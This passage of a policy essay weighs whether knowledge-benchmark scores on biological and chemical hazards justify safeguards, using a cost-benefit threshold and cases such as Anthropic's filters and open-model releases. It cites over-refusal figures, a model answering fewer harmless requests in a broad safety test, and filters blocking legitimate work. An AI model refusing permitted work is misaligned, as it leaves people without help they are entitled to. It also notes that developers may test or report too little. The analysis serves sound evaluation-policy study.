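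The six benchmarks don't include WMDP, VCT or any other test designed for hazardous capabilities. So the study is good evidence that general benchmarks can't meet the Code's requirements, but not that developers had nothing suitable. Adding the 1,681 biology and chemistry questions in WMDP's public version would increase the count about a hundredfold, but those questions only test whether a model can pick the right answer. Counting questions can show that nobody has tested a capability, but not whether an existing test measures a capability well.

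### Whether to act on knowledge scores

Given this evidence, developers and regulators can either add safeguards when a model scores highly on knowledge tests or wait until harder tests and trials show that it is dangerous.

The argument for acting early is that scores are available within days, whereas a laboratory trial takes months, and by the time its results are out, people are using newer models. Ho and Berg add that even laboratory trials may not settle the question, because a trial can be easier than making a real weapon in some respects and harder in others. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its safeguards because the risk was plausible and the tests could not exclude it. A developer that waits for proof may never get it, or may get it only after someone has misused the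 model.

Those who want stronger evidence first can point out that a high score now does little to distinguish models, since all 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts on some tests. A rule requiring safeguards for every such model would cover all 13, including any that posed no real danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens something that was holding back a particular person or group. A model that explains how to enrich uranium doesn't supply the centrifuges. A state with a nuclear industry might already have them, so the same explanation could matter more to that state.

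Unnecessary safeguards also have downsides. Anthropic accepts that its filters will inevitably block some legitimate work, though it expects this to affect only a narrow range of requests. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless biology questions in BioTIER, but only 81.5% of the harmless requests in a broader safety test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that overly strict evaluations could also make evaluators lose credibility, so that people ignore them when a real danger appears.

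Much of this disagreement turns on what "acting" involves. Suppose an unnecessary measure costs *C*, and failing to take a necessary one costs *L*. If the measure would prevent the harm completely, taking it is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds:

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 20, a narrow filter might have a *C* of 1, which makes it worthwhile when the probability is above about 5%. Withholding the model entirely might have a *C* of 10, and the probability would then have to exceed 33%. In the earlier example, a pass on the weak test raised the probability to 28%, which would justify the filter but not withholding the model. A pass on the better test raised it to 70%, which would justify either measure.

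The losses in this calculation are invented, and nobody can put precise values on them for a biological weapon. But the calculation shows how a knowledge score can be strong enough evidence for one decision and too weak for another. Acting early makes sense when a precaution imposes little burden and can be reversed, as Anthropic's was meant to be, but it makes sense to ask for harder tests before taking a drastic step.

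This compromise works less well for open models. People who download a model can retrain it and may remove its safeguards, so the developer's main choice is whether to release it. Withholding a model is a greater sacrifice than restricting access to it, and the developer can't reverse a release. This is a reason to run the harder tests before releasing an open model, even if its knowledge scores are no higher than those of a model that people can use only through a company's servers.

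Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding before the tests begin what result would count as dangerous. The threshold should be practical to measure and closely linked to a specific threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Without a threshold agreed in advance, a developer that dislikes a result can always find a limitation in the test, since every test has some.

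Ho and Berg note that developers may benefit from testing or reporting too little, because evidence of danger brings extra restrictions. If the rules require proof of danger before any safeguard applies, a developer gains by not looking for it. Requiring safeguards until a harder test shows they are unnecessary gives the developer a reason to run that test, although someone independent would need to check that the result reflects the model's full ability.
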